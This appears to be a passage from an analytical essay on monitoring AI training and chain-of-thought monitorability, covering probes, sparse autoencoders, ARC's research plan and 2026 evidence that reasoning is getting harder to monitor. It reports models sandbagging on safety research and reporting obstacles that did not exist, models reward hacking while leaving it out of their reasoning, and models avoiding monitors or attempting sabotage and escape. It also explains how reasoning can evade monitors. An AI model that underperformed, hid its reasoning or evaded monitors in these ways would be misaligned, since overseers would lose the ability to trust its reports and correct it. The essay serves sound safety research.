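An ability can also get worse, or disappear, while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a small Pythia model on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The model's accuracy fell below chance and later recovered, while its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which tested a model with 11.5 million weights, concludes that a model can have an ability in the middle of training and lack it at the end, with no sign of the change in the loss curve. A good test result halfway through training would therefore be weak evidence that the finished model has a safety-relevant ability, such as refusing harmful requests.

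### Watching for changes of character

After a model has learned from general text, developers fine-tune it on narrower data, which can change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured such changes along directions chosen in advance. The direction for flattery, for example, was the model's average activations over flattering answers minus its average over answers without flattery. The further fine-tuning moved the activations along a direction, the more strongly the model usually showed that trait afterwards. In a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192, checking one direction takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 140 billion to run the model.

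This method finds only traits that somebody has thought to measure. Researchers can look for other changes by fitting a crosscoder to the model before and after fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to fine-tuning on narrow data, describes a test for new features that divides the length of a feature's column for the original model by the sum of its column lengths for both models. A result near 1 means that only the original model has the feature, and a result near 0.5 means that both have it equally. With lengths of 0.1 before and 0.9 after, the result is 0.1, so fine-tuning probably created or greatly strengthened the feature, but somebody still has to find out what the feature does.

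### What the observations cost

Google DeepMind has published unusually detailed figures on how much computation the most thorough kind of inspection takes. Its Gemma Scope project trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on the Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. This took about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-weight model (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope*, 2024) and over 20% as much as training GPT-3 (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024).

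The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 22,500 terabytes. For the 9-billion-weight model, activations for 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes at each place the team recorded. That model had trained on about 8 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many. Storing activations for all of those tokens at three places in each of its 42 layers would have taken more than 10 exabytes, the same order of magnitude as the estimate for the larger model above.

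Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. Storage suited them because they used the same data to train many autoencoders. A flight recorder would have to keep its data for years, and most of it might go unread, so replaying short sections of training on demand looks cheaper.

Google DeepMind's successor project covers models with up to 27 billion weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as before, and trained more than a trillion weights in total. Some of its tools follow features across several layers. In a naive implementation, the computation for these tools grows with the square of the number of layers, but efficient programming makes it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.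 The paper also reports that autoencoders still miss some features completely.

Both projects studied finished models. Ge and colleagues report that the computation a crosscoder requires grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. If builders repeated something like the first Gemma Scope for 32 checkpoints, and each repeat took 15% of the computation used to train the model, the inspection would take almost five times as much computation as the training.

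Simple probes are far cheaper. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning runs on one or a few chips, with a small set of measurements taken throughout. One probe measures, every 25 to 50 steps, how far the model's predictions on a fixed set of ordinary text have moved from the original model's. Another measures the direction in which the activations have shifted since the last checkpoint. Together the probes added about 9% to the cost of a run. That figure comes from one practitioner's small experiments. The share could be lower in a large run because the test text needn't grow with the training data.

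Verma's experience also shows why builders need something besides the training score. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Who reads the alarms

Someone has to interpret the probe results. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that trained DeepSeek-V4 models further for specialised work, a dashboard logged the usual training statistics every 500 steps, along with scores on small tests of specialist and general ability. The dashboard took no action by itself, but a developer could pause training and inspect the recent data if the score on a set of 200 Python problems kept falling.

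Donaghy and colleagues describe a case where this kind of monitoring helped. In an early attempt at their run, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The team investigated and found that part of the attention code was producing gradients of exactly zero, and that another set of weights had been growing steadily to compensate. The size of the gradients, a single crude number, was enough to show that something was wrong inside the model, but engineers had to work out what it was.

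That approach works for a handful of numbers, but following 98,304 features through 32 checkpoints produces about 3.1 million. An automatic check that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise about 3,100 false alarms, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about 13 weeks. Some alarms would come from features that had merely drifted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists drift as a cause of false positives when researchers compare models.

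Tuning the alarms to give fewer false warnings can make them fail when the training method changes. In experiments on grokking, Howe built a detector that combined several signals. On ordinary runs it warned 10,400 steps ahead with very few false alarms, but it failed when Howe changed the way the networks trained, because the signals that had prevented false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A simpler probe still worked, though it was more likely to give false alarms on networks that only looked as if they were about to generalise. The detector's failure is a serious limitation for safety monitoring, since builders often change their training methods.

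AI models can do much of the reading. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of features, and McDougall and colleagues used a language model instead of people to judge how readable features were. This saves a lot of labour, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's requirement that the AI under investigation must have had no influence on the tools. A builder who uses one version of a model to inspect the next would have to show that the earlier version doesn't have the same fault it is being used to find.

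### Describing the algorithm as training writes it

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how ARC hopes to detect each piece of structure as training adds it to a model. ARC hopes to use these pieces to calculate how often the model would do something catastrophic, which goes further than searching a record for suspicious events. Developers would then train the model to reduce that frequency.

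ARC's reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished model would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the algorithm form during training might still understand it. This argument is about the worst case, and ARC doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles weights this thoroughly.

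The calculation is meant to replace testing on samples, which is a poor way to find rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one input in a billion, testers need to run about 3 billion inputs without a failure. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 3 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the test would take about 7% of the computation used in training. Testing for a failure rate below one in a trillion would take about 67 times the computation used in training. Even then, the result holds only if the test inputs resemble the real ones, and a deceptive model might behave well because it recognises a test.

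ARC therefore looks for methods that never assume unseen cases resemble those already seen. Its researcher illustrates this by estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate initially assumes that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so it counts every unchecked number as 0 and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be some structural reason, which people can find and add to the estimate.

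This is practical only if the estimate takes less compute than the sampling it replaces. ARC has a method that achieves this for simple networks with random weights and random inputs. But training against the estimate means recomputing it repeatedly as the weights change. If each estimate took 7% of the compute used for the training run, a hundred of them would take seven times as much as the run itself. Finding the structure must also take little compute, and it can't depend on people. If a person needed one hour for each of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, the work would take about 40 years of full-time labor. ARC says only that the overhead should be "manageable" and gives no figure.

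The plan also has a large gap, because ARC doesn't yet know how to detect the non-random structure in the weights that makes trained networks interesting, or how to use it in an estimate. Its researcher admits that the organisation has no non-trivial example of this problem that it fully understands, and writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Nanda's modular addition network could be a useful test case, since people already know which algorithm it learned and roughly when.

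## Reasoning written in plain language

Yudkowsky proposed his log of readable thoughts as a safety device, but language models write out a chain of thought because it helps them solve harder problems. Builders can turn this text into a design constraint by accepting that the inside of the network is opaque but requiring any long computation to pass through text that people can read. An ordinary transformer partly meets this requirement, because its architecture forces long computations through text, though not necessarily readable text.

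### Why long computations have to be written out

A transformer runs through all its layers once for each token it writes. Each layer computes the activations at a position from the layer below, using that position and earlier ones. A model with 80 layers can therefore do at most 80 steps that build on one another in a single pass. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't add steps.

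To get information back to the first layer, the model has to write a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, up to 1,001 × 80 = 80,080 steps can build on one another.

If someone rearranges five cups 100 times and calls out each move, a listener can keep track by writing down the new order after every move. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that written steps greatly help transformers with problems of this kind. It also proved that a transformer of fixed depth can, with *T* written steps, solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. Without written steps, it can solve only problems that need a fixed number of steps, however long the input.

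*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a trained model loses the text it has written. Small transformers had to combine 8 to 128 moves, each one of 60 permitted rearrangements of five objects, so a guess at the result is right one time in 60. Models that wrote down the running result solved the task at every length. When the researchers erased this text just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. On mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

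Shuffling the sentences of the chain of thought did not hurt the model's performance, which suggests that a model can extract the answer from the finished text in one pass. The long computation happens while the model writes the chain, so monitoring should focus on that stage.

Tasks that a model can do in parallel gain little from written steps, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). The proofs describe what happens as problems get longer, but only experiments can show how hard a problem a particular large model can solve in one pass.

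### What the text need not contain

The architecture guarantees only that the text carries information the model uses, so a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by 41 researchers from AI companies and other organisations, describes this as unlikely by default because models learn from a great deal of human writing before they learn to reason at length.

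A model doesn't have to write down reasoning that fits into a single forward pass. For example, it can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did so was wrong. A motive may also be short enough to stay out of the text, just as a person can decide in a moment to do a job badly even if the job takes all day.

OpenAI reported a possible example in November 2026, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Its researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In a test with matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of a hidden checklist when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. In most of the sessions that first caught the researchers' attention,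 the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. Whatever the cause, someone reading the chain of thought would usually not have found it.

### The case for keeping the text readable

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a monitor can learn from a chain of thought. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning anyway, which is useful to the monitor, but further training could change this tendency.

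Korbak and colleagues base their argument for safety mainly on the claim that a model would probably have to plan at length to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack or copy its own weights without anyone noticing. If it plans in readable text, an automated monitor can flag the plan before the model acts. Models have written phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

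"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes several ways developers could lose the ability to oversee a model by reading its reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in readable English. Developers may also reward the reasoning text itself for being short or inoffensive. Rewarding pleasant answers can change the reasoning too, since the same weights produce both. New architectures might allow long computations without any words.

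The paper recommends that developers measure how readable a model's reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. If readability declined during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. The paper doesn't recommend preserving readability in every case, because supervising a model's reasoning might sometimes make the model safer.

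### Measuring monitorability and paying for it

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The evaluations are of three kinds:

| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
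| Intervention | They changed the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and its behaviour changed | Evidence that the hint made the difference |
| Process | The problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems | The steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | They can measure some property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task | Whether the result has that property |

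Scoring an intervention test requires some care, because the model would sometimes have succeeded without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

score = min(*F* / *R*, 1),

where *F* is the share of successful runs with the hint in which the monitor credits the hint, and *R* is the smallest share that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then caused at least 60 of every 80 successes, so *R* is 0.75. A monitor that credits the hint in 60% of successes scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

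OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers in almost every setting, though it worked very poorly on one test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement-learning runs did little to reduce monitorability, but two runs are too few to rule out a reduction at a larger scale.

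The researchers also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation or slightly lower ability that comes with choosing the smaller model.

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while one with 7 billion weights needs 20,000. The large model uses 140 trillion operations and the small one uses 280 trillion, twice as many. The small model probably also takes longer, but it gives the monitor 20 times as much text. The actual increase in computation depends on the models and tasks. OpenAI trained each model in its series only once and compared their abilities only in mathematics, science and coding.

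A developer can also get more text by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. This improved monitoring, mostly because the models' reasoning about the follow-up question revealed more than their answers to it. Asking only in suspicious cases keeps the extra computation small. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less demanding measurement, in which an ordinary language model rates the text for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer.

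### Why tidy reasoning can be worse evidence

A penalty for writing "Let's hack" applies to the words, so a model can avoid it by leaving them out.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while cheating always earns 1. The developer then subtracts 0.7 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly now earns 0.3, less than honesty, but cheating silently still earns 1. Training therefore favours silent cheating over both.

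Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) rose by 26%, while words associated with it fell by 61%. The share of hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

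If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. The text would have looked cleaner even though there were more hacks.

One can reply that monitors still catch a lot by reading imperfect text. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors usually did much worse without the text. In November 2026, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

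This is a good argument for reading the text, but it doesn't show that clean text is good evidence of a safe model. Suppose that 1% of runs contain misbehaviour and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the text omits 11.2% of the misbehaviour and the monitor finds nothing, the chance that a run contains any falls from 1% to about 0.11%. If the text omits 36.4%, the chance falls only to about 0.37%. The omissions may also be concentrated in one kind of misbehaviour, which the monitor would then miss every time. Omissions matter most when the actions look normal and the reasoning is the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail in this situation.

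### Reasoning in internal vectors

A looped transformer can do more work before it writes anything. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, describes the basic idea, which is to send an interim result back through the network several times. With a block of 20 layers and four loops, it could work like this:

1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of perhaps 8,192 numbers.
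2. The vectors pass through the 20 layers.
3. The model sends the resulting vectors back to the first of those layers, without choosing a word.
4. After the fourth time through, it turns the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and writes one.
5. That token joins the text, and the process starts again.

The model gets 80 steps per token but stores the weights of only 20 layers. Each pass still takes the arithmetic of 80 layers, since every loop runs all 20. But looping may let the model fit a computation between two tokens that would otherwise need several written tokens, because a vector can hold far more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 8,192 numbers takes up about 131,000 bits, although a model won't use all of that capacity.

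In the problem with the cups, an ordinary model that writes down the arrangement after every move leaves a list that anyone can check. A looped model could work through several moves before it writes the next arrangement. The arrangements in between would exist only as activations, and a programmer who wanted to see them would need tools like those researchers used to trace Haiku's addition.

He and colleagues show that their limits apply to any fixed number of passes. A model with four loops per token can do a longer computation before it needs to write out steps, but it still has to write them out if the computation is long enough. If a model could keep looping for as long as a problem required, it would no longer need the text as working memory.

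An unusual architecture doesn't have to make reasoning harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared a diffusion version of Google's Gemma with the ordinary model and found them about equally monitorable, although the diffusion model wrote less. But the diffusion model never misbehaved on the one dataset meant to reveal misbehaviour, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

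### What changed during 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute had forecast such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some of the properties weakened faster than the institute had expected.

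The clearest measurement is of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was about 6 minutes. If planning resembles mathematics in this respect, a model could work out a plan that would take a person 20 minutes without writing it down.

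Models have also become better at following instructions about what to put in their reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this inability as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gave a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on texts of 10,000 characters. By September, the rate on texts of about 1,000 tokens was 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. These three figures are comparable with each other but not directly with the March figure, because shorter texts are easier to control. In tests, recent models also avoided monitors more often than earlier ones.

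Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, but architecture explains only part of the change. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence. Better prediction is the main aim of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text, so ordinary progress weakens the constraint even if developers keep the same architecture.

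The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. The research behind OpenAI's March announcement found that it made models much worse at controlling their reasoning, while the November study found that it can make them better. The November study acknowledges that its two measures, reasoning without text and control over the text, are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

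### What the laboratories have promised

Leading laboratories have done more to report the decline in monitorability than to prevent it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, the kind of reporting Korbak and colleagues had requested. OpenAI has also released many of its tests for others to use and added results to the system cards of earlier models. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) says that under a European code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office. A developer can meet a reporting requirement and still release a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

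Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, has warned against a race toward AI that people cannot monitor. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published figures for how well the company's models predict text, and argued that all developers should use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, his proposal would have developers commit not to pass an agreed level until their ability to monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

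This would be a stronger commitment than reporting, but rival companies would have to agree to it. It also wouldn't necessarily preserve readable reasoning, since Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI is investigating one alternative, monitoring activations, which would require developers to interpret the model's internal numbers again.
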